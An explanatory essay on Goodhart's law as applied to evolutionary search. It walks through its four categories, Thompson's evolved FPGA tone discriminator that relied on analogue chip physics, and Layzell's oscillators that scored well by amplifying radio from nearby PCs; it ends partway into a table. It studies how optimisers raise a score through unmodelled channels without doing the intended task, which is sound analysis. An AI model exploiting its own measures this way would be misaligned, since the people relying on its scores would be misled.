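# Evolved circuits and simulator exploits as cases of Goodhart's law

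## Evolutionary search and the four categories of Goodhart failure

Evolutionary search is a family of design methods in which a computer scores a set of candidate designs, builds new candidates from the better ones, and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Engineers have used it to lay out circuits, schedule workshops and control robots. Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy, where the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

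In a few experiments, evolutionary search raised the score in ways the experimenters had not accounted for. An evolved circuit for telling two tones apart came to depend on the analogue behaviour of one particular chip. Another circuit, which was supposed to oscillate, picked up radio signals, and simulated creatures moved by exploiting errors in the physics code. Whether these are cases of Goodhart's law, and if so of which kind, depends on how the search works and on what exactly the law covers.

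### How a genetic algorithm works

The best-known form of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland first described in the 1960s. It needs a way to write any candidate solution as a string of symbols, usually bits, and a fitness function, the formula that scores each candidate and so determines which ones reproduce. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Each move (forward, backward, left or right) takes two bits, so a complete route takes 200. The fewer steps the robot is from the exit after following a route, the higher that route's fitness.

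A run starts with a population of random strings, most of them useless. The computer scores every string and then picks parents in pairs. Fitter strings are more likely to be picked, and the same string can be a parent several times. With some fixed probability, the computer then crosses the two parents over by cutting both at the same random point and swapping the tails. In Mitchell's example, the strings 10000100 and 11111111, cut after the third bit, produce 10011111 and 11100100. Finally, mutation flips each bit with a very small probability, say one in a thousand, so 00000100 might become 01000100. Once there are as many offspring as strings in the old population, the offspring replace it and the computer scores them. Each round is called a generation, and Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 generations or more.

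Almost every part of this recipe varies in practice. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) mentions several ways of selecting, such as discarding the worst half of the population and copying the rest, or assigning offspring in proportion to fitness. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a population of 50 strings, each 1,800 bits long. Thompson copied the best string unchanged into the next generation (elitism) and chose the parents of the other 49 by rank, so that the top string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one. Pairs crossed over with probability 0.7, and each new string carried 2.7 mutations on average.

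Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) point out in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that under rank selection, the fittest string gets the same expected number of offspring whether it is far ahead of the rest or only just ahead. A trick worth a hundredth of a point can therefore spread through a population if the scoring is precise enough to register it. The designer's intentions affect the search only through the encoding and the score, and no step of the algorithm depends on how a candidate got its score. If one string solves the problem and another only exploits a flaw in the measurement, but both score 0.8, they have equal chances of becoming parents.

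### Scoring in simulation and on real hardware

The score comes from a test, run either in a computer simulation or on a physical object. For electronic circuits, evaluation in simulation is called extrinsic and evaluation on real hardware is called intrinsic, a term Thompson and colleagues credit to Hugo de Garis. Intrinsic evaluation became practical with the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in on-chip memory. When the experimenter writes a candidate's string into that memory, the candidate becomes a working circuit that can be fed signals and measured.

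Simulation is attractive because it can run faster than real time, though it doesn't always. Thompson and colleagues note that detailed semiconductor physics often takes too much computation to simulate, and that testing a vision-guided robot in the real world is simpler and faster than simulating what it would see. Simulators therefore leave things out, and a design that works in one may behave differently once built, a difference called the reality gap. Thompson and colleagues wanted anyone who evolves designs in simulation to build and check some of them at regular intervals.

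Real hardware leaves nothing out, including the physical behaviour that circuit designers normally suppress. A human designer of digital circuits works with an abstract model in which a transistor is a switch, either on or off. Real transistors pass through every voltage in between, so the designer has to stop those in-between states from influencing the result, usually with a global clock that makes each part of the circuit wait until the others have settled. Every abstraction brings a constraint of this sort, because the designer must suppress whatever the model ignores. A circuit that evolves on the chip itself is under no such constraint. Thompson and colleagues saw this as the attraction of the method, since it allowed behaviour that conventional design rules out. The drawback is that the resulting circuit may not work on other chips.

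A candidate's score depends on whatever the program computes in a simulation or whatever happens physically in a hardware test, including bugs in the program and physical effects that the experimenters had not considered.

### Goal, proxy and threshold

The usual vocabulary for Goodhart's law in this area comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on an earlier list by Garrabrant. The paper considers a system with a set S of possible states and a regulator who prefers some states to others. The true goal is a function G that assigns a number G(s) to each state s. The regulator does not know enough to act on G and instead acts on a proxy M, which gives each state a measurable score M(s). In the simplest version, the regulator picks a threshold c and keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising the proxy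 makes its statistical relationship to the goal collapse.

Evolution doesn't use a fixed threshold. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant name evolutionary selection as another form of selection pressure, in which the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next. The number of possible states can be very large. A string of 1,800 bits, for example, has about 10^542 possible values.

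No one could check that many strings for the top scorers. Evolutionary search instead breeds from the best strings of each round, which gradually moves it into regions of S that random sampling would almost never reach.

For M to be a function of the state, a state has to include the chip, the temperature, the cables and the test equipment as well as the bit string, because a circuit's score depends on all of them. The designer's own description of S usually leaves some of these out, and might include only the bit strings.

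A strong correlation between M and G before the search begins is only limited evidence about what the search will find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, makes the formal point that a positive correlation in some reference distribution does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected target value. A proxy therefore needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. The paper also warns against assuming that stronger optimisation always reduces performance on the target.

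### The four categories

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four categories and the hardest to escape. In its simple model, M = G + normal(μ, σ²), the score M is the goal value G plus random noise. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably had lucky noise too, so its goal value will tend to be lower than its score. *New paper*, a summary of the four categories from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example from basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player of the day, who was six foot three.

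How much damage the noise does depends on the shape of its distribution. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the goal has three times the variance of the noise. A candidate with a score of 8 then has an expected goal value of 6 and an expected noise value of 2. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this situation benign because the expected goal value keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers fades to zero.

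Noise can be more harmful when it occasionally produces enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case where large errors tend to accompany small goal values, and the expected goal value falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises.

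Extremal Goodhart concerns states far from those in which anyone has observed the relationship between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it using Bayes' rule, but a sharp change in the relationship outside the familiar range is harder to anticipate. MIRI's example treats height as a proxy for basketball ability. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at eight foot eleven, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

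Manheim and Garrabrant split this category in two. In model insufficiency, the proxy is based on a simplified relationship that is nearly right in the region the designer observed. They write M = G(s) + G′(s), where the second term is the error from the simplification. For example, the goal might equal x − 0.01x³, while the designer has only seen values of x between 0 and 1. In that range, the proxy M = x is off by at most 0.01. At x = 10, the proxy is 10 and the goal is 0.

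In regime change, the relationship between proxy and goal changes beyond some boundary a. The simple model is G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument for measuring wind speed that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Readings may predict wind damage very well below that limit, but a designer who relies on the same relationship above it will underestimate the damage, however carefully they fitted the relationship.

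Both of these categories need only selection, which means choosing among states by their scores without acting on the variables that produce the scores. Intervention means acting on a variable to set its value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, a drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and, shortly afterwards, a storm occurs. Selecting days with low mercury therefore also selects stormy days, but forcing the mercury down by some other means only makes the barometer misleading and has no effect on the weather. In the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes, an intervention is an appropriately exogenous causal process, roughly one that comes from outside the system under study, and it has no essential connection with human action.

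Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes and thereby breaks the link that made the proxy informative. It takes three forms, depending on where the regulator acts:

- The regulator may set a shared cause of metric and goal. Suppose that pupils' results on two tests correlate because both draw on general test-taking skill. A teacher who drills that skill changes the very thing that tied the results together, and the correlation that remains is likely to be weaker. The pupils may still be better off; further drilling just achieves less.
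- The regulator may set an intermediary on the path from goal to metric. A doctor who wants to cure an infection and watches the thermometer can give a drug that lowers the fever. The reading improves, and the infection may be no better.
- The regulator may set the metric itself, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

Causal Goodhart failure can occur even when the initial model is correct. A builder may know a region's winds perfectly, then build so many windmills that they change the wind and make that knowledge out of date. Manheim argues in *Non Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that caution helps less here than with regressional and extremal effects. One can push a metric gently and check the results from outside, but it is hard to foresee how an action will change causal relationships. Manheim's example is removing birds that eat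 crops, when the same birds also eat pests.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, this agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and applies its own selection first. In their model, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus a variable X, and the agent's metric is the agent's goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero and is independent of the agent's goal, the agent's metric is uncorrelated with that goal over the full set of states. But the regulator keeps states that score high on its own metric, and these tend to have high X. Where X is positive, the agent's metric rises with the agent's goal, so the regulator's selection ends up serving the agent.

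The other variety is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Here the regulator causes the problem by offering an incentive, which adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals. In the normal cobra effect, the agent then changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects, which produces regressional or extremal effects.

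Manheim and Garrabrant say that the categories often occur together. Mateusz offers another scheme, which uses causal diagrams, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness*.

### Unmodelled channels

An unmodelled channel is a way for a candidate to affect its score that the designer's model of the test leaves out. Step counters are an everyday example. In *When a Step Is Not a Step!* (O'Connell, ÓLaighin and Quinlan, 2017), volunteers wore five activity monitors at once while doing activities that involve no steps, with ten people per activity. A wrist tracker counted about 23 steps a minute while people stood at a sink washing and drying dishes, but almost none on an exercise bike. A thigh sensor counted none at the sink and about 97 a minute on the bike. At that rate, an hour and three quarters of cycling would register 10,000 steps, a popular daily target.

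These devices could count steps well during walking. In an earlier test by the same group, four monitors counted real steps with average errors between 1.4 and 4.6 per cent. But a walking test cannot show what a counter does on a bike. The channel also depends on the combination of sensor, body and activity, so moving the device from thigh to wrist closes one channel and opens another.

The same channel can operate in several ways. A doctor who uses step counts from thigh sensors to pick out the most active patients will select some cyclists, even though nobody has intervened on anything. An employer who pays staff by the step may soon find them using exercise bikes to raise their counts. If the doctor is interested in exercise in general, however, the cyclists belong on the list, and the count is a suitable measure by accident.

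Manheim and Garrabrant call something close to this an ignored additional cause, meaning a variable X that affects the metric but not the goal and that the regulator did not take into account. In their simple model, the metric is normally distributed around X + Goal. They classify the resulting failure by how X varies instead of giving ignored causes their own category. If X varies in the way the regulator expected the error to vary, it only worsens the regressional effect. If X is distributed differently, the result is model insufficiency, and if X contains some nonlinearity, the result is regime change. If an agent with an incentive changes X on purpose, the result is a cobra effect.

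The experimenter selects among evolved circuits by score, but each circuit is a physical object that can affect its surroundings during the test. It is not a regulator, and it does not appear to be an agent with an incentive. Raising a score through an unmodelled channel might therefore be one of the four failures, a mixture of them, or something the scheme does not cover.

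## Thompson's tone discriminator: a circuit that used the analogue behaviour of its chip

Adrian Thompson evolved the tone circuit at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s, and it is probably the most famous result in the field. It is an awkward example of Goodhart's law because the circuit did what its score measured, so whether anything went wrong depends on what the goal was.

### The chip and the task

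The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 4,096 logic cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell has wires to its four neighbours. It can compute any logical function of two inputs and some functions of three, and can pass a signal straight through from one neighbour to another. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output in fixed positions, and set the other cells to produce a constant. Each candidate string had 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell in the corner. No setting of these bits can damage the chip, so the computer could load random strings without checking them.

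The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Ideally, the output would go to 5 volts as soon as one of the tones began and to 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, since a circuit can count the ticks between one peak and the next, and the slower tone will give ten times as many. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also work, but Thompson allowed neither these nor a clock. The chip's cells react in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task could not be done.

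A circuit could conceivably have got round the ban by using a ring oscillator, a loop of cells in which a circulating signal serves as a clock. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, reports that Thompson thought this unlikely to evolve because it would need far more than 100 cells.

### The fitness function and its two constants

To score a candidate, the equipment played it ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in a new random order every time and with no gaps. During each tone an analogue integrator added up the voltage at the output pin. A high reading meant that the output had spent most of the tone near 5 volts. The score was

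fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit can answer "high" to either tone. Since the output stays between 0 and 5 volts, the largest difference comes from holding 5 volts throughout one tone and 0 volts throughout the other.

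The constants k₁ and k₂ correct a flaw in the measurement. A circuit that simply connects its input to its output is useless, because its output averages about 2.5 volts on both tones. But the integrator responded slightly differently to fast and slow square waves, and the ratio of the constants implies that this circuit's readings were about 0.7 per cent higher at 1 kHz. With both constants set to 1, it therefore got a positive score, which was small but enough for rank selection to favour it, and Thompson found that the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson chose k₁ and k₂ by experiment so that these circuits would score zero.

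This is a clearer case of Goodhart's law than anything later in the experiment, because a quirk in the measuring equipment raised the scores of circuits that could not do the task at all.

In earlier experiments, Thompson had scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1, and those experiments failed. For the search to work, very small improvements had to raise the score. The integrator could register them, so selection could also act on small differences in voltage that a purely digital test would have ignored.

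### The run

None of the 50 random strings in the first generation could do the task. The best of them held its output at 5 volts whatever the input. Thompson attributes its score, just above zero, to noise, although the formula alone would also give a constant output a sliver of credit because k₂ is slightly larger than k₁. The best circuit then developed like this:

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
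|---|---|---|
| 220 | copy of the input, with a fast ripple | copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | mostly high, with occasional low pulses | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steady at 5 V | not yet steady |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 V, apart from rare spikes | 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
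| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip's logic can switch, so the voltage wobbled just below the normal level for a logical 1. A plain copy of the input averages 2.5 volts for either tone and would have scored zero, so the circuit's score presumably came from the ripple. A circuit that holds 5 volts for one tone and copies the other earns about half the maximum score.

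The neat response to the 1 kHz tone then disappeared. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were behaving as high-gain amplifiers joined in loops, which is what they physically are, and not doing logic. Sometime before generation 2,800, the output also switched from high for the slow tone to high for the fast one, which the formula allows.

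Thompson ran the search for about another 1,000 generations after the last spikes had gone, saw no further change, and took the best from generation 5,000 as the final circuit. The whole run took two to three weeks. It tested 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, for a total of 250,000 tests of five seconds each.

### Which cells mattered

The final circuit was a tangle of feedback loops with no recognisable modules. Thompson first deleted from the diagram every wire and cell that had no path to the output, which left about half the circuit.

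Thompson then ran a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and picked another. These tests were longer than the ones used during evolution, but they still failed to detect the small harm done by clamping certain individual cells in the top-left corner. Once all of those cells were clamped, the damage was obvious. Thompson settled those cases by hand, watching an oscilloscope for stray spikes for several minutes at a time.

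The working circuit used 32 cells. Some of them were missing from the diagram of connected paths because nothing they computed could reach the output through the normal wiring, but clamping them still made the circuit worse. Clamping those in the top-left corner had a small effect, either some unwanted pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Two working connections passed through one cell at the bottom right, but its own output was unused, and clamping it degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

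### The 1999 analysis

At the time, Thompson could not explain how the circuit worked. In 1999 he and his colleague Paul Layzell published a long attempt to find out.

They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and redrew the circuit on that basis. It fell into three parts, which they called A, B and C. The feedback loops in A and B run through gates such as AND and OR, in which one input can fix the output whatever the other input is. Whenever the square wave is high, a cascade of these gates breaks every loop in A and B, and both parts settle at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which produces the circuit's output, feeds that output back to itself and so holds its last value.

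The circuit therefore does nothing during the high half of each cycle. It changes its output only after the input falls, and settles on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds. The high pulse lasts 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one, so the answer depends on the pulse's length, even though nothing in the circuit was running to time it. One short pulse sends the output high, further short pulses leave it there, and one long pulse brings it down again.

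Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time and saw no activity, and these signals included at least one from every loop, observed while the circuit still worked. They also designed a detector using two spare cells, in case very brief pulses were circulating unseen, and it detected none.

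They also tried to reproduce the circuit in simulation, but the simulated version never distinguished the tones, even when they extensively varied its time delays and stray capacitances. A version built from separate chips wired to imitate the FPGA's cells also failed. The real circuit worked and the simulated one did not, which is the reverse of the usual reality gap.

Thompson and Layzell found a clue in the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor to respond to frequency at all oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell picked up an unused input. Part A of the final circuit still oscillates in one of two ways after a pulse, and parts B and C turn the difference in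 the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage well enough to simulate it.

They could not explain how the length of the pulse sets the starting state of part A. They ruled out circulating signals, self-heating and metastability, in which a gate's output lingers between 0 and 1. They guessed that the cause was a parasitic capacitance, an unintended store of charge somewhere on the chip, that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

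The unconnected cells all lie on or next to the path of the signals from part A to the other two parts, where timing is critical. When Thompson and Layzell changed the delays along that path in simulation, they got the same kind of fault as when they interfered with the cells. The cells therefore seem to fine-tune the delays.

Thompson had chosen not to impose a digital model on the circuit, so he expected some kind of physical effects. But even the models he and Layzell tried afterwards left out the effect central to the circuit's timing.

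### Temperature, position and other chips

The circuit's only time reference is the physics of its components, so its behaviour changes with temperature. During evolution, the chip's case was at 31.2 ± 5 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit outputs a steady 5 volts for frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz, which leaves a wide margin around both test tones. Between those frequencies, the output flickers from one level to the other.

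Warming the chip moves these limits up and cooling it moves them down. Thompson warmed it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the slow tone jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. The circuit worked perfectly within the 10-degree range that the population was exposed to during evolution.

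The circuit worked over roughly the same temperature range that the laboratory went through during the weeks of the run. This suggests that coping with about 10 degrees of variation became part of the test, apparently without anyone planning it. The run included no similar test on a second piece of silicon.

Thompson tested this by loading the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population contained a perfect circuit again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit got worse and another member worked perfectly. Thompson and Layzell later put the circuit on another chip of the same type, and it performed worse there as well.

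### What the retellings changed

Popular accounts make the results more dramatic. Davidson writes that the circuit had 32 essential cells and five more with no route to the output, and that it stopped working without those five. In Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the circuit has 37 cells, and disabling any one of the five unconnected cells stops it from telling the tones apart. The 37 is probably the sum of Davidson's two numbers. Thompson's paper gives 32 for the whole working circuit and appears to include the unconnected cells in that number. Clamping one of the unconnected cells severely degraded the circuit's performance, but clamping those in the top-left corner had very little effect.

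Thompson's score was a difference in voltage, not a rate of correct answers, although Damn Interesting also reports that the circuit identified the tones more than half the time by generation 1,400. The circuit worked perfectly only at the laboratory's temperatures, but it still worked with occasional faults at the temperatures Thompson tried outside that range. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories by researchers in the field, says that it worked only at the laboratory's temperatures.

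The circuit did not work reliably on other chips, according to Damn Interesting, which is close to what Thompson and Layzell found. Some retellings exaggerate this and say it did not work at all on any other chip. Complete failure on other chips did happen to a different evolved circuit, more than twenty years later.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The experiment was hard to repeat for a long time because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon afterwards and manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit does. It became easier to repeat when independent programmers worked out the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA, and presented it at a conference in 2015.

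Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used this chip to evolve clockless circuits in a block of 96 cells. One of their tasks, which Thompson had also set, was to evolve an oscillator with a fixed target frequency. The fitness was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target and n is the number of pulses counted in one second. A score of 1 means the count is off by one pulse, and the best circuit reached this score in fewer than 100 generations. On an oscilloscope, however, its voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals. Later counts missed the target by as much as 100 pulses a second, which would score 0.01. The score did not measure whether the pulses were evenly spaced or whether the count would be the same in the next second. Whitley and colleagues mention the one-second test as a possible cause of the instability.

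They then loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third produced a signal of about 30 kHz with a different shape. As a baseline, they had built a simple ring oscillator by hand and run it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. The differences between chips therefore had little effect on the hand-built design, but the evolved circuit depended on them. The evolved oscillator was also sensitive to temperature. When the researchers heated its chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped until the chip had cooled.

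In 2021, Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator. Their open-source software, *BitstreamEvolution*, has fitness functions for pulse counts and voltage variation, but none for tones. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports mapping the old Xilinx chip onto an iCE40 and evolving a working tone discriminator. This suggests that the task doesn't require some peculiarity of the XC6216 line, although any one solution may still depend on the particular chip it evolved on.

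Much of the difficulty comes from the number of tests. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each circuit, so loading 250,000 circuits would take about ten days, not counting the tests themselves. The 2022 replication could reconfigure its chip over 130 times as fast as earlier approaches. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, cut loading times by up to 79 per cent by removing redundant data from the configuration files, which saves more than 11 hours over an experiment with 250,000 circuits.

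Hackaday's *Yo Dawg, I Heard You Like FPGAs* (2019) reports that students at Cornell University emulated the old Xilinx chip inside a modern FPGA and used it to attempt Thompson's task. Such an emulation copies the logic of the chip's cells but not the electrical behaviour that Thompson's circuit relied on. A reader commented under the article that the students could not evolve a design.

*Evolution in Materio* describes an attempt to evolve a discriminator for 100 Hz and 5 kHz tones in a physical material. Fitness was the percentage of output samples on the correct side of a 0.1-volt threshold, the sort of all-or-nothing scoring that had failed for Thompson. Some runs failed too, but the researchers evolved a working discriminator.

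### Was it a failure?

The score measured the difference in average output between two tones, on one corner of one chip, at whatever temperature the laboratory was. If that was the goal, the final circuit succeeded. It scored by telling the tones apart, whereas a plain wire could score only through measurement error. The unexplained timing effect raised the score by making the circuit better at the task.

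The circuit also served the purpose of the research. Thompson presents the tone task as a first step rather than an application, and he told Davidson, "I'm just trying to explore what evolution will do." For that purpose, a tidy digital circuit would have been a much less interesting result.

Someone who wanted to manufacture the circuit would judge it differently. Davidson notes that conventional microprocessors typically work from −20 to 80 °C, and that a circuit that needs a temperature controller is no longer cheap or low-power. A manufactured component also has to work on every chip of its type. The circuit fails by this standard, but the score did not measure performance on other chips, and temperature affected it only through the natural variation in the laboratory.

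For an ordinary digital design, performance on one chip is good evidence of performance on another. Even the hand-built oscillator of Whitley and colleagues, which had no clock, varied by only a few per cent between chips. Among designs like these, a good score on one chip is a decent proxy for general usefulness. Thompson's search could go beyond such designs, and the same test was much less informative about the circuits it reached. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes this as evolution offloading part of its work onto conditions that are only implicit in the test.

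Some properties that the score didn't measure turned out well. The circuit handles a wide range of frequencies on either side of the gap, although it was evolved using only two. The run didn't test long-term reliability either, and an evolved circuit could in principle work correctly for hours and then change permanently. Thompson and Layzell considered this very unlikely here, because the high half of every cycle resets the circuit to a fixed state.

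Thompson wanted robust circuits eventually, so criticising this one for lacking robustness does not turn a success into a failure by widening the goal afterwards. He called over-specialisation the outstanding problem with the method, and the same paper proposes testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. But robustness was not a goal of this run, so on that reading the run itself did not fail. It would have been a mistake, though, to put the winning circuit into a product on the basis of its score.

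## Evolved oscillators that picked up radio signals

Thompson's circuit was hard to analyse partly because nobody can probe a single cell inside an FPGA. Paul Layzell, who analysed it with Thompson, built a test board that largely avoids this problem and used it to evolve circuits from individual transistors. One of the tasks was to oscillate at a fixed frequency. Half the runs produced working oscillators. Unlike Thompson's tone discriminator, some of the other circuits got high scores without doing their task, by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

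### The evolvable motherboard

*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches. Small plug-in boards hold the components, from single transistors to whole integrated circuits, and the switches determine which pins connect. Layzell put the number of possible circuits at 10^420. A computer can set the switches for a new candidate circuit in under a millisecond, and the experimenter can then probe any connection or replace components.

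The switches serve as wiring, but they are semiconductor devices, and a closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms with a little capacitance and inductance. This mattered from the first experiment, in which Layzell started the search from a poor NOT gate, a circuit whose output should be low when its input is high and vice versa. Over some 470 generations the gate's score tripled, mainly because the evolved version connected its transistor to 0 volts through several switches in parallel, which lowered the combined resistance. Layzell had supplied no adjustable resistors, but changing the number of 50-ohm switches in parallel has much the same effect.

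### Why the score rewarded noise

The oscillator's target frequency was 25 kHz, or one cycle every 40 microseconds. In a conventional design, a capacitor discharging through a resistor sets the frequency, and a slower oscillator needs a larger capacitor or resistor. Large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip, so manufacturers generally add them outside it, at some expense. Layzell wanted a precise oscillator without these capacitors, and made ten transistors available to the search.

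Layzell and Jon Bird of the University of Sussex later wrote up the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). They explain that oscillators are difficult to evolve from transistors. A loop of logic gates will probably oscillate, but a network of transistors does so only if its steady voltages and currents are right, and random connections almost never achieve this. Layzell confirmed the difficulty in preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. If no circuit in the population oscillates, none is rewarded, so selection cannot favor one over another.

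Layzell therefore rewarded the amplitude of the output even when the output was only noise. This was a sensible first step, because an oscillator is roughly an amplifier that feeds its own input, and a circuit that puts out a lot of noise is at least amplifying something. But a signal's amplitude does not indicate where the signal comes from.

### The fitness function

A frequency-to-voltage converter measured the output. For any signal above 10 millivolts, it produced a voltage between 0 and 6 volts in proportion to the frequency, and Layzell adjusted it so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts. After loading a circuit, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle and then took 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart. With the absolute-value bars that its sense requires, the formula was

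fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the amplitude and f the frequency, both averaged over the 20 samples. The fraction divides the lowest of the 20 frequencies by the highest, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal and approaches 0 for an erratic one. The last bracket is largest when f is 25 kHz and falls by 1 for every hertz of error in either direction. Without the absolute value bars, it would reduce to −f, and the slowest signals would score best. The constant k converts hertz to volts. Since 25,000 Hz corresponds to 3 volts, k is 0.00012 volts per hertz, and the frequency part adds at most 3 to the score.

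Layzell set the 60 Hz limit so that circuits would get no credit for the frequency of mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain. Layzell had therefore foreseen that a circuit might get credit for an outside signal, but the formula did not guard against interference at higher frequencies.

### Ten oscillators and some radios

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target.

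Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals, between about 10 and 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequencies. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. These signals happened to be steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell do not report how many circuits did this, or whether all ten unsuccessful runs ended this way.

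A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, because otherwise the faint voltage that a radio wave induces in a short piece of metal would collapse. The copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial. They were connected to an open switch, which nominally disconnected them but in reality only had a very high impedance of at least 100 megaohms, about two million times that of a closed switch. This high impedance made the switch a suitable input for a receiver, and the transistors amplified the signal.

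Bird and Layzell also had more direct evidence of the high impedance. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high while the person remained there, but it fell if the person made contact with earth. An electrometer, an instrument for detecting electric charge, behaves the same way. The paper doesn't report the obvious further test of switching off the PCs, and at least one of them had to stay on to run the experiment.

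A 25 kHz signal completes 50 cycles in 2 milliseconds, but it may be steady for those cycles and quite different a moment later. The one-second test that Whitley and colleagues used had the same weakness. If Layzell's instruments took up to 5 milliseconds to settle, they probably could not follow fast changes within a 2-millisecond window, so an erratic signal would have looked smoother than it was. The whole test, including loading, took only about 8 milliseconds.

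### How a receiver could outscore an oscillator

The values in the following table are invented, but the amplitudes of the oscillators and receivers fall within the ranges that Bird and Layzell reported. Bird and Layzell do not give the unit of a. The table uses volts, which seem the most likely unit, because in millivolts an amplitude of 100 mV would be entered as 100 and would far outweigh the frequency term, which never exceeds 3.

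| Circuit (invented values) | Amplitude a | Average frequency | Lowest to highest frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
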